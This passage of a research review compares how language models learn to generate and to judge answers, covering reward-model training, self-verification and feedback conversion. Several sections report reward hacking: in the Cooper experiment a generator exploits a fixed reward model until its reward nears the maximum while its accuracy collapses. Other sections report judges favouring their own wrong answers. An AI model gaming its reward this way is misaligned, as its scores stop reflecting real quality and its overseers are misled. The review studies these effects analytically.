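| GRM loss, retested | Llama 3.2 3B, 400,000 | RewardBench | 72.8 | 71.2 |
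| Writing both answers first (GRAM) | Llama 3.1 8B, 400,000 | RewardBench | 80.7 | 85.1 |
| Writing both answers first (GRAM) | Llama 3.2 3B, 400,000 | RewardBench | 79.0 | 83.6 |

In the retest, GRM's text loss helped the 8B model but slightly hurt the 3B model, which also lost nearly four points on HHH-Alignment. GRAM's first stage added more than four points at both sizes.

GRAM also suggests that practice in writing answers can help a model judge them even when the practice doesn't favor better answers. Its first stage treats the better and the worse answer of each pair as equally good targets, so the model can learn what answers to a prompt look like and how two of them may differ, but not which to prefer. In a test on judging summaries with 5,000 labeled pairs, a model without the first stage reached 56.5% accuracy, barely above guessing. A first stage on 100,000 unlabeled pairs unrelated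 to summaries raised this to 67.4%, and one on 100,000 pairs of summaries raised it to 74.7%.

Some of the gain from the first stage may come from extra training, because a model that skips it also trains less overall. A successor, *GRAM-R²* (2025), adds written reasoning and self-training on unlabeled data and credits both for its better generalization, so its results do not isolate the value of learning to write.

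### Training models only to judge

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model only to judge makes it better at solving problems. They used Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

At each training step, the current model writes several answers to each math problem in a batch, and a program marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers throw out malformed answers and problems that the model never solves, then select equal numbers of right and wrong answers from a variety of problems. The model then reads each selected answer with its problem and writes a judgment of whether the answer is correct. Reinforcement learning with GRPO rewards the model for correct judgments and never for solving a problem.

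For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with GRPO in the usual way, rewarding each correct solution. Both kinds of training lasted 1,000 steps, with the same batch size and source of problems. The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem, and average answer length in tokens.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to generate | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to generate | Tokens, trained to judge |
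|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models trained only to judge solved about as many problems on average as those trained to solve them, with shorter answers. At 7B, they used about a quarter as many tokens. Accuracy differences varied widely between benchmarks. The 7B model trained to judge was 3.8 points ahead on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, but 6.4 points behind on the 2025 AIME, a hard contest with only 30 problems. The researchers report no error ranges, and a difference of a point or less in the average could easily be noise.

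Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to better self-checking, because a model that notices a mistake early can skip long, useless checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 turn solutions to 1,545 problems into unfinished solutions with planted errors. The model trained to judge recovered and reached the right answer more often than the model trained to generate, which did only slightly better than the untrained model. But part of the difference in length may be due to reinforcement learning on solutions making answers longer. The main results do not include the untrained models' answer lengths, which would show whether this happened.

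### Whether generation training improves judging

Chen and colleagues report that learning to judge improves generation, but learning to generate does not improve judging. They tracked how well the 1.5B model judged its own answers during generation training and saw no corresponding improvement. They also tested all three sizes on solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

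| Model | Untrained | Trained to generate | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.58 | 45.95 (+0.37) | 62.31 (+16.73) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.82 | 55.19 (−4.63) | 65.69 (+5.87) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.46 | 68.84 (+4.38) | 69.50 (+5.04) |

Generation training raised judging by 4.38 points at 7B, nearly as much as training on judging itself. That gain is enough to rule out a general claim that learning to generate leaves judging unchanged, although the average change across the three models was only 0.04 points, which seems to support the asymmetry. With only three models, and a drop of similar size at 3B, the results don't show whether the gain at 7B is the start of a trend with size or an accident.

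### How strong the evidence is

The main comparison is between two kinds of training, so it does not show how much either improved on the starting model. However, the researchers report results for the untrained 1.5B model in a separate test, where the model answers each question 32 times and its most common answer is scored.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained to generate | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
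| MATH500 | 52.2% | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.4% | 23.4% | 25.8% |
| Minerva | 14.3% | 15.8% | 16.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Training only on judging raised problem-solving accuracy by two to three and a half points on the three larger benchmarks. Training on generation raised it by only one or two points, so it is a weak baseline.

A separate experiment on the same 1.5B model also suggests that Chen and colleagues' generation baseline was weak. In *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the untrained model scored 54.6% on MATH500, averaged over single attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning on correct solutions raised the score to 57.6%. Chen and colleagues report, by the same kind of average, 53.7% after generation training and 54.6% after training on judging. The two groups used different training problems and sampling settings, so the figures are not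 strictly comparable, but a better-tuned generation baseline might have beaten training on judging, at least at this size.

The choice of Qwen2.5 raises another doubt, because its models are known to improve at math even when the rewards have little or nothing to do with whether an answer is correct. If almost any reinforcement learning on math problems brings out abilities these models already have, practice at judging could raise their accuracy without any skill carrying over. A useful control would be to train the same models with randomly assigned rewards for their judgments, but Chen and colleagues report no such run. Spurious gains could explain much of a two- or three-point rise in accuracy, but they would not easily explain why the 1.5B model became a much better judge or why the models trained to judge were better at recovering from planted errors.

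It is also unclear how separate the two tasks are. One way to judge a solution to a math problem is to solve the problem again and compare the answers. A model that judges this way practices solving even when it is trained only to judge, and it is rewarded whenever its own solution leads it to the right verdict. Such training would be useful, but it would not show that a distinct skill of criticism improves generating. The overlap could also explain the 7B result in the other direction, since a model that judges by solving would judge better once it could solve more problems.

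These experiments all concern mathematics, where a program can label every answer. Labels would be much harder to get for essays or advice, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other domains or larger models. The generative-verifier experiments, which used a different model family, Gemma, also showed that training on judging data can improve solutions. They used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, so they support the general idea but do not replicate the result.

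### Why the experiments disagree

Zhang and colleagues found that writing practice consistently improved judging, while Chen and colleagues found almost no improvement on average. The most important difference is that Zhang's verifiers trained on judgments throughout, in addition to writing practice, while Chen's generators never practiced judging. Whatever Chen's generators learned about correct solutions was therefore tested on a task they hadn't trained for. Both results can be true if writing teaches a model things that help with judging, but the model learns to use them only by practicing judging.

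The training methods also differ in how much new information they supply. Supervised training on correct solutions gives the model a target for every token, often from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers gives one score per answer and makes some answers it already produces more likely. A model could therefore learn much more about judging from a thousand unfamiliar correct solutions than from reinforcement of its own answers.

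Whose answers a model judges may affect how well judging transfers to generating. Chen's models judged their own current answers, so each judgment was about a mistake the model was making. The researchers contrast this with earlier work that trained models by imitation to judge other models' answers. That training made the models' own answers shorter but sometimes slightly less accurate.

The studies also measure judging differently. Cobbe's and Zhang's verifiers have to rank answers to pick the best one, and models in reward-model tests have to pick the better of two. Chen's models have to label a single answer correct or incorrect. Suppose a judge gives every correct solution a 90% chance of being right and every incorrect one a 70% chance. It ranks them perfectly, but if it labels anything above 50% correct, it will accept them all and be right only half the time on a balanced test. Generation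 training could therefore improve a model's ranking without improving its labels, and Chen's table would not show that improvement.

The studies also measure writing differently. Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, which rewards variety, whereas Chen and colleagues averaged over all attempts, which rewards consistency.

### Training both roles together

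If practice at each task can help the other, it makes sense to train a generator and its judge together. Updating the judge during training can also stop the generator from learning to produce answers that the judge overrates, but only if the new training labels are more accurate than the judge's current judgments.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early experiment, Yuan and colleagues used a single model to generate and judge answers. The model wrote several answers, scored them following a written instruction, and was then trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. The updated model did both jobs in later rounds. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), Shi, Huang and colleagues credit this approach with improving both skills, but note that it needs a strong starting model or prior training on judging. Any flaw in the model's judgment also enters its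 next round of training data, and this would be worse if the model favored its own writing.

Mutual-Taught uses two networks and updates them in turn. The generator writes answers, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the generator on the ranked pairs. The reward model then trains on new pairs, in which an answer from the updated generator counts as chosen and one from its previous version counts as rejected. The method uses no human labels and relies on the assumption that the updated generator's answers are usually better.

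Shi and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B and raised the generator's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.1% to 54.1%. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Repeated DPO without updates to the reward model reached 47.2%, so the updates may have added about seven points. The researchers also report that the reward model came to match GPT-4o on RewardBench.

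Mutual-Taught uses two checks to guard against bad updates. The researchers save several versions of the generator during each round, keep the one whose answers most often beat the previous generator's, and stop if none is good enough. They also drop a training pair if the reward model scores the older answer much higher. Both checks rely on the current reward model, so if the generator has learned to produce a kind of bad answer that the reward model overrates, that answer will pass both checks and enter the reward model's training data as an example of good writing. The improvement on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an outside judge, suggests that this problem stayed limited over two rounds of generator training.

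Cooper, the method from Hong and colleagues, trains a generator on math problems with GRPO, using scores from a reward model that can see the reference answer. At every step, it also updates the reward model on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solution is one of the generator's own answers that a rule-based program, separate from the reward model, has accepted. The program misses many correct answers because it cannot read unusual formats. In one test, it recognized only 345 of 549 correct answers, but 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct. A language model creates the incorrect solution by rewriting the correct one to end in a wrong answer, and the program checks that the new answer is wrong.

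The table shows the average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated with Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

For Qwen2.5, *Cooper* reports average accuracies of 54.9% for the untrained model and 38.9% for the one trained against a fixed reward model, but its scores on the five benchmarks average to the lower figures in the table. By either calculation, training against the fixed reward model sharply reduced the generator's accuracy, even as its rewards rose to nearly the maximum of 1.0. This pattern is typical of a generator that has learned to exploit its reward model. With Cooper's updates to the reward model, rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

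Most of Cooper's benefit came from preventing this collapse. It beat the plain rule-based program by only half a point. The reward model's accuracy stayed at about 89.7% throughout training, so it did not become a better judge in general, even though it became much harder to fool. Cooper and Mutual-Taught keep the two roles in separate networks that exchange only training data, so they cannot show that one skill improves the other inside a shared backbone.

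DeepSeek's V4 models train both roles in one network, but DeepSeek's account does not isolate the effect of judging on writing. Chen and colleagues tried to isolate it on a much smaller scale by comparing generation training alone with three ways of combining the two tasks in one network. The table gives average accuracy on their six benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
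| Both tasks in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| 400 steps of judging, then 600 of generation | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases of generation and judging | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating between generating and judging worked best at every model size, with gains of 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points over training on generation alone. Training on both in every step helped only the smallest model and hurt the largest, so the schedule may matter as much as combining the tasks. At 3B, training on judging alone reached 29.5%, and adding generation brought no further gain.

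The network is trained to judge solutions, but its judgments never serve as rewards for its own solutions, so the generator has no learned judge to exploit. The rewards for both tasks come from a program that compares final answers with a reference. The method therefore works for math problems but would need a different source of labels almost anywhere else.

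## Measurements of how well existing models generate and judge

The training experiments cover a handful of small models, mostly on math. Researchers can measure writing and judging in far more models if they use existing ones, but they don't control how those models were built. If the models that write best also judge best, one skill may have produced the other, or larger networks and better training data may have produced both.

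### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) made an early comparison in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned five language models of different strengths to answer questions, judge whether an answer contained a flaw, and write a critique describing the flaw. Each model trained on all these tasks together, so the results measure gaps between the skills, not transfer. The main task was to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting.

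The researchers put the three skills on one scale by using each to choose between answers:

- G (generation) is the average quality of a single answer.
- D (discrimination) is the average quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- C (critique) is the average quality when the model critiques both answers and a person keeps the one with the less serious valid criticism.

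Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly (G). Using its yes-or-no judgments to choose between two answers raises this to 65% (D), and using its critiques raises it to 60% (C). The GD gap (D minus G) is then 15 points, the GC gap (C minus G) is 10, and the CD gap (D minus C) is 5. Even a perfect judge could reach only 75%, because both answers would be wrong a quarter of the time. A positive CD gap suggests that the model can detect flaws that its critiques fail to describe.

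Saunders and colleagues found positive GD and GC gaps except where a model could not do the task at all. The CD gap, between detecting flaws and explaining them, was positive for summaries and for a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a reading-comprehension test. For summaries, it stayed about the same size as the models got stronger.

A positive CD gap may not reflect hidden knowledge of flaws. A model might recognize the writing style of a careless labeler and mark the answer down without noticing anything wrong with it. The critique score also has an advantage, because a person checks each critique and the model gets credit for lucky guesses. The human ratings of the summaries were imperfect too. Unassisted raters must have missed many flaws, because people who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more.

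### Recognizing facts and recalling them

*The Future of Facts* compares the two skills on simple facts, where researchers can control what a model has read. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre invented 150 facts, for example that something called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and had language models write ten sentences stating each one. They fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences alone. They tested generation by asking for the cure, and verification by asking whether a given candidate, either Hoibalbali or a wrong one, was the cure. None of these questions appeared in the training data, so both skills had to come from the same statements.

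The models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. The gap between the two abilities usually closed with more training, although the smallest Phi-4 model kept one throughout. The training loss fell steadily while the gap opened and closed, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the gap.

When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the original facts collapsed. Their ability to verify those facts declined more gradually and settled at a higher level, especially in the larger models. In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on the original sentences rewritten to give a different answer. The models soon generated only the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. The training data did not include any statement that the old answer was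 wrong. A judge built on such a network could therefore approve outdated answers that the same network would no longer write.

The researchers could not control what commercial models had read, so they compared stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which get different amounts of coverage. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the final score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, an average of 84%. The raw figures overstate the gap, because guessing would average 50% on these yes-or-no questions and almost never produce an exact score. Even so, GPT 5.4 got about two thirds of the way from guessing to perfection on the yes-or-no questions, compared with about half of the way on recall.

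For all three kinds of fact, the models went through the same stages as in the controlled experiment. They could neither verify nor recall facts with little coverage, could verify but not recall those with more, and could do both for those with heavy coverage. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve recall, and the smaller models in each family had a wider gap between verification and recall.

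The evidence that commercial models also retain outdated facts is weaker and comes from the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs. For a given rank, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 wrongly accepted songs that had held it a week earlier or later more often than random songs from the top ten. Confusion about dates would produce the same pattern, and Gemini 3 Flash was about as likely to accept a song from the following weeks as from the preceding ones.

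### Whether better generators are better judges

Text that teaches a model a fact helps it both state and check that fact, so models that have learned more should tend to be better at both. Liu, Liu and Cohan tested this with 15 models on everyday requests in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025). They scored each model as a generator by how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, and as a judge by how well its choices between answers agreed with GPT-4o's, after correcting for chance agreement.

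The table shows Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if both put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are sets of test requests, and the Arena-Hard requests are harder and more technical.

| Requests | All comparisons | Only comparisons where GPT-4o was consistent |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.743 | 0.839 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.793 | 0.971 |

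The last column excludes every pair of answers for which GPT-4o's preference changed when their order was swapped, which removed more than half of the comparisons. The excluded pairs were probably the hardest to judge, so the highest correlations describe how well models judge fairly clear cases. Correlations were also generally lower when a weaker model replaced GPT-4o.

Using GPT-4o as the standard for both skills can inflate the correlation between them, because a model whose preferences match GPT-4o's will score well as both a generator and a judge. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the labels instead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of 23 models as a judge, up from tenth with GPT-4o's labels.

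Liu and colleagues also compared judging skill with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between answers. The correlation was 0.856 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.885 with Claude's, so the link does not depend on the same model grading both skills. However, scores on IFEval, an automatic test of whether models follow precise instructions about things like format, had a correlation of 0.919 with the Arena ranking, even though IFEval involves no judging. Judging skill seems to predict writing quality largely because capable models do well on most tests.

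The correlation had clear exceptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked 38th in Chatbot Arena and Mistral Small 71st, but Mistral Small agreed with GPT-4o more often as a judge. Liu and colleagues warn that a developer could raise a model's judging score by fine-tuning it as a judge, without improving its answers. The correlation is also consistent with the self-verification experiment, in which training models to generate barely changed how well they judged on average, because differences between finished models may have causes other than practice at either task.

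Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with known answers, which removes the problem of shared taste. They had 11 models judge answers to math problems, factual questions and programming tasks. The correlation between a model's accuracy at the task and its accuracy as a judge was 0.80 for math, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for code. (These are Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves instead of the rankings.)

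But the experiment's design produces part of this correlation. Every pair included the judge's own answer, and the accuracy figure counts only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. A model that always picked its own answer without reading either would score 90% as a judge if its answer was correct in 90 of 100 such pairs. A weaker model that did the same and was right in 40 pairs would score 40%. Better generators would therefore score higher as judges even if every model chose this way.

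### Judging one question at a time

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model judges best on the questions it can answer itself, which a correlation across models does not establish. The study used 11 judges and 21 tasks. Each judge answered the questions, then labeled answers from three other models as correct or incorrect.

Across models, the better generators were again usually the better judges. Each judge also seemed to do much better on questions it had answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 91% on those questions and 35% on the rest. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepted.

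F1 can fall this far even if the judge is equally good on both sets of questions. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, its F1 is about 91%. If only 20 are correct, its F1 is about 58%, because it accepts more incorrect answers than correct ones. Questions the judge fails to solve tend to be hard for the other models too, so fewer of the answers to them are correct.

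Lin and colleagues therefore separated the cases by whether the judged answer was correct, and found that this mattered more than whether the judge could answer the question. All 11 judges were too lenient. The share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct.

To remove this effect, the researchers used a partial correlation. For each question, G records whether the judge answered correctly, J whether it labeled the other model's answer correctly, and A whether that answer was correct. With r for the correlation between two of these, the partial correlation is

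r(G,J | A) = ( r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A) ) / √( (1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²) ).

For example, if r(G,J) is 0.4, r(G,A) is 0.5 and r(J,A) is 0.6, the partial correlation is about 0.14. Most of the correlation between answering and judging would come from both being easier when the other model's answer is right. Lin and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are only weakly correlated when models judge in the usual way.

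Giving the judge its own answer as a reference raised the correlation between how well models answer and how well they judge by 0.35 on average. With this method, a developer can choose a judge by how well it answers the questions. The higher correlation is weaker evidence of a shared skill, because a judge that compares every answer with its own will naturally be right when its own answer is right.

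### Judges that favor their own answers

A judge that shares a network with a generator may also share the generator's mistakes. Several groups, including Panickssery and colleagues (2024), have studied self-preference, the tendency of language models to prefer their own answers when judging, and often found it stronger in more capable models. Chen, Wei and colleagues point out that these studies mostly used open-ended tasks like dialogue and summarization. A strong model may prefer its own summary because the summary is better, which is hard to distinguish from bias without a correct answer to compare against.

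Pairs in which exactly one answer was correct were again used, this time to separate legitimate self-preference, where a model prefers its own correct answer, from the harmful kind, where it prefers its own wrong one. When the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, preferred its own answer to a math problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on math problems and 73% of the time on factual questions. On both kinds of question, stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to prefer their own answer.

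The two percentages are compatible because a strong model's own answer is rarely the wrong one in such a pair. A model that always picked its own answer, and whose answer was right in 95 of 100 pairs, would have a legitimate share of 95% and a harmful rate of 100%. The high legitimate share is therefore weak evidence that the model can notice its own mistakes.

The harmful rate has a different weakness in that it does not separate favoritism from repeated error. A model that misunderstands a problem while solving it may well misunderstand it again while judging, and would then prefer the same wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. Judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out longer reasoning before giving a verdict, which suggests that shallow checking is at least part of the problem. Whatever the cause, using a generator to score its own answers is risky because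 it is least reliable at judging the mistakes that training most needs to correct.

### Values inherited from pretraining

Reward models with a separate scoring head can also inherit preferences from the network they start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work with the same method, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

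The difference held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. The differences were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations.

The generators had the same leanings before anyone turned them into reward models, and so did the pretrained networks behind them. To find the words on which two generators differ most, Christian and colleagues adapted the implicit reward. The log-ratio of the two models' probabilities can be large even for words that neither would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

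score = ½ (p + q) × ln(q / p),

where p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.6, the score is about 0.63. If p is 10⁻¹² and q is 10⁻⁹, the logarithm is almost four times as large, but the score is practically zero. When they compared the small Llama and Gemma models on the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol.

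The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings, so differences between annotators could not explain any remaining gap. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. More data helped, and they estimate that offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. In an exploratory test with reward models built on Qwen, even 100,000 pairs did not close the gap with the Llama and Gemma models.

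A striking gap also remained in two reward models trained with GRM, even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. GRM preserves a network's ability to write and might also preserve its values. Christian and colleagues say that testing this would need a more targeted experiment, since the GRM models also used different training data. The results mostly concern one-word answers, so they don't show how much of the gap would carry over to a generator that trains on these scores and writes whole paragraphs.

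### Mismatch between a generator and its reward model

A reward model can do well on standard tests and still misjudge the generator it is supposed to train. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built ten generators and ten reward models of varying quality from the same base model, Llama 2 7B, and used every pairing for reinforcement learning. Better generators and reward models produced better results up to a point, after which improving either made no further difference.

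To find out why, the researchers collected answers to 1,000 prompts from two of the generators and asked people which answer they preferred. Their best reward model disagreed with the people in 35% to 40% of cases, but it easily distinguished good answers from bad ones in the original dataset. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another about 27% of the time. The two generators were fairly close in quality, which probably made their answers harder to rank than those in the dataset.

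Lu and colleagues propose a measure called SEAM to find the prompts where this mismatch is worst. For each prompt, they collect bad answers r₁, r₂ and so on, and compute

SEAM = Σ P(rᵢ) × max( R(rᵢ) − R(good), 0 ),

where P(rᵢ) is the probability that the generator writes the bad answer, R is the reward model's score, and "good" is a known good answer. A bad answer counts only if the reward model prefers it to the good one, and it should count more if the generator is likely to write it.

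Long answers have extremely small probabilities, so in practice the score uses the average log-probability per token. This makes the scores negative, and a lower score is meant to indicate a worse mismatch. But if the log-probability replaces P(rᵢ), errors on answers the generator is less likely to write count more, when they should count less. A bad answer overrated by 0.5 contributes −0.5 if its average log-probability is −1, and −1.5 if it is −3. The practical score may therefore work mainly by detecting the reward model's errors.

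Removing the 20% of prompts with the lowest SEAM scores improved the trained generators' performance by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. Using GPT-4 to write the bad answers gave the best results. The reward model also misjudged deliberately garbled answers, but the generator would almost never have written them.

SEAM assumes the generator and the reward model stay fixed while it scores the prompts, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the generator. Cooper and Mutual-Taught (both 2025) avoid this assumption by updating the reward model as the generator changes.

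## How written feedback is turned into reward-model data

Suppose a language model writes this summary of a meeting: "The team approved the budget. The website and the survey are due on Friday." Someone who attended replies: "Good length, but the budget was deferred, not approved. Name who owns each task."

In the comment, the reader praises one thing, corrects another and asks for a third. They give a reason for the complaint about the budget and point to the sentence at fault, but don't say how serious each fault is, or whether every meeting summary should name task owners or only this one. They also express no doubt. A less certain reader might have written "I think the budget was deferred".

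To convert such a comment into training data, a developer can have a language model score the summary, rewrite it, generalize the comment into a rule, or break the comment into a checklist. All four methods require the model to guess at things the reader never wrote, and the resulting data do not distinguish those guesses from the reader's opinions.

### Scoring the answer

The simplest method is to give a language model the summary and the comment and ask it for a numerical rating. The model might return 3 out of 5 overall, or separate scores such as accuracy 1, completeness 2 and length 5. The developer can train a reward model to predict these ratings, or pair the summary with a higher-rated summary of the same meeting.

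An overall rating omits why the reader gave the score and where the fault was. A response described as "Accurate, but twice as long as it needed to be" could also get a 3. Attribute scores preserve a little more information. The low accuracy score shows what kind of fault the reader found, but not that it was in the sentence about the budget, or what the team decided.

Converting a comment into a rating also requires a judgment of severity that the comment does not contain. The converting model has to decide how much worse a false statement about the budget is than a missing name, and one model might choose a 2 where another chooses a 4. The rating doesn't record whether the reader was stating a general policy or a passing wish, or whether they were sure or guessing.

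Some methods for generative reward models score the model's critique instead of the answer. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two. RC-GRPO rewards a reward model for giving reasons consistent with a human critique. RM-NLHF rewards similarity to the human critique and trains a second model to estimate this reward where no human critique exists. For example, one critique of the meeting summary might catch the budget error but miss the task owners, while another does the reverse. Both might score 0.5, which wouldn't show what either critique missed.

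### Rewriting the answer

A language model can also rewrite the summary as the comment suggests, producing what researchers call a refinement. The method goes back to *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), which used it to train a generator to summarize Reddit posts.

The researchers wrote comments on 100 post summaries written by InstructGPT. They then gave the same model each post with its summary and comment, and it wrote 20 refinements of the summary. The researchers selected the refinement closest in meaning to the comment according to an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the selected refinements from the posts alone.

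This selection rule works when a comment describes what the better text should contain. A summary that mentions a deferred budget and task owners will resemble the comment about the meeting. The rule can fail when a comment is a request to remove something, because "leave out the part about the survey" may resemble a summary that still includes the survey.

On 100 new posts, evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human ones 51% of the time, although its training data drew on only 100 comments. Two details weaken this result. A model fine-tuned on the original, unrefined summaries reached 44%, and both figures have a standard error of 5 points. The human summaries were also relatively weak, because Reddit users had written them for their own posts. In a later study, evaluators preferred paid annotators' summaries to Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time.

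In that later study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues named the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) and used about 5,000 comments from paid annotators. Each comment addressed the most important shortcoming of one summary. They had a model write five refinements per comment and compared several ways of selecting one. The table shows how often people preferred the selected refinement to one picked at random.

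| Selection rule | Preferred to a random pick |
|---|---|
| Most similar to the comment | 48.3% |
| Model judges whether the refinement improves on the original, average of five wordings | 56.0% |
| Reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons | 63.3% |
| Longest | 65.0% |

Selecting refinements by their similarity to the comment no longer helped. The researchers suggest that their earlier comments often spelled out what the refinement should include, while the annotators' comments were more varied. They adopted the model's judgment as the more general rule, although taking the longest refinement worked better on this task. Length probably helped because 77% of the comments were about coverage, meaning that the summary had left out something important.

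The mathematical justification for ILF shows how much the method depends on selection. The ideal generator would write each answer y to a prompt x with probability proportional to exp(b × R(x, y)), where R measures quality and b is a positive constant. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so ILF samples refinements and should, in principle, weight each one to correct for how likely the rewriting process was to produce it. Scheurer and colleagues assume that this likelihood is about the same for every refinement, then let b grow without limit, which puts all the weight on the refinement with the highest R. Training minimizes −ln π(y*|x), where y* is that refinement, and no later step corrects the mistake if the selection rule misjudges quality.

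With only 100 of the annotators' comments, the fine-tuned model did worse than the instruction-tuned model that had written the original summaries, so the 2022 result did not carry over to comments from strangers. With 5,000 comments, the fine-tuned model wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to the annotators' summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the instruction-tuned model and 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on the annotators' summaries. The best system combined ILF with a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons, which picked the best of 64 summaries. Evaluators preferred its summaries 50.8% of the time, compared with 45.1% when the same reward model picked from the instruction-tuned model's summaries, which suggests that the comments contributed something the comparisons had not.

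### Which models can use a comment

Rewriting works only if the model can follow the comment. The ILF researchers tested this by asking models to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. In the 2023 version of the test, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter version did so 8.2% of the time, and the smaller ones less than 2%. The researchers therefore used only the largest models for refinements.

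By 2024, much smaller models were writing the refinements. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) applied ILF to short Python programs, using a refinement model of 6.1 billion parameters fine-tuned on programs that people had repaired. They discarded every refinement that failed unit tests. Fine-tuning the generator on the rest raised the share of problems it solved on the first attempt from 26% to 36%. The researchers add that a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 can often write the refinements without special training. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) likewise had Mistral 7B, an ordinary chat model with 7 billion parameters, revise its own answers.

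Size is therefore no longer the main obstacle, but someone still has to check the refinements. Automated tests can check a program but not a meeting summary. In the 2023 summarization study, the selected refinements addressed the comment's main point only 57% of the time. Refinements written without any comment did so 31% of the time, by luck or because the fault was obvious.

### From a refinement to a preference pair

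ILF uses each refinement as an example for the generator to imitate. To get reward-model data, a developer also keeps the original answer and labels the refinement as chosen and the original as rejected. This saves the work of comparing the two answers, but the labels can be wrong. In the 2023 study, people preferred the selected refinement to the original 69% of the time, counting ties as half, so roughly three in ten such labels would have contradicted people's preferences.

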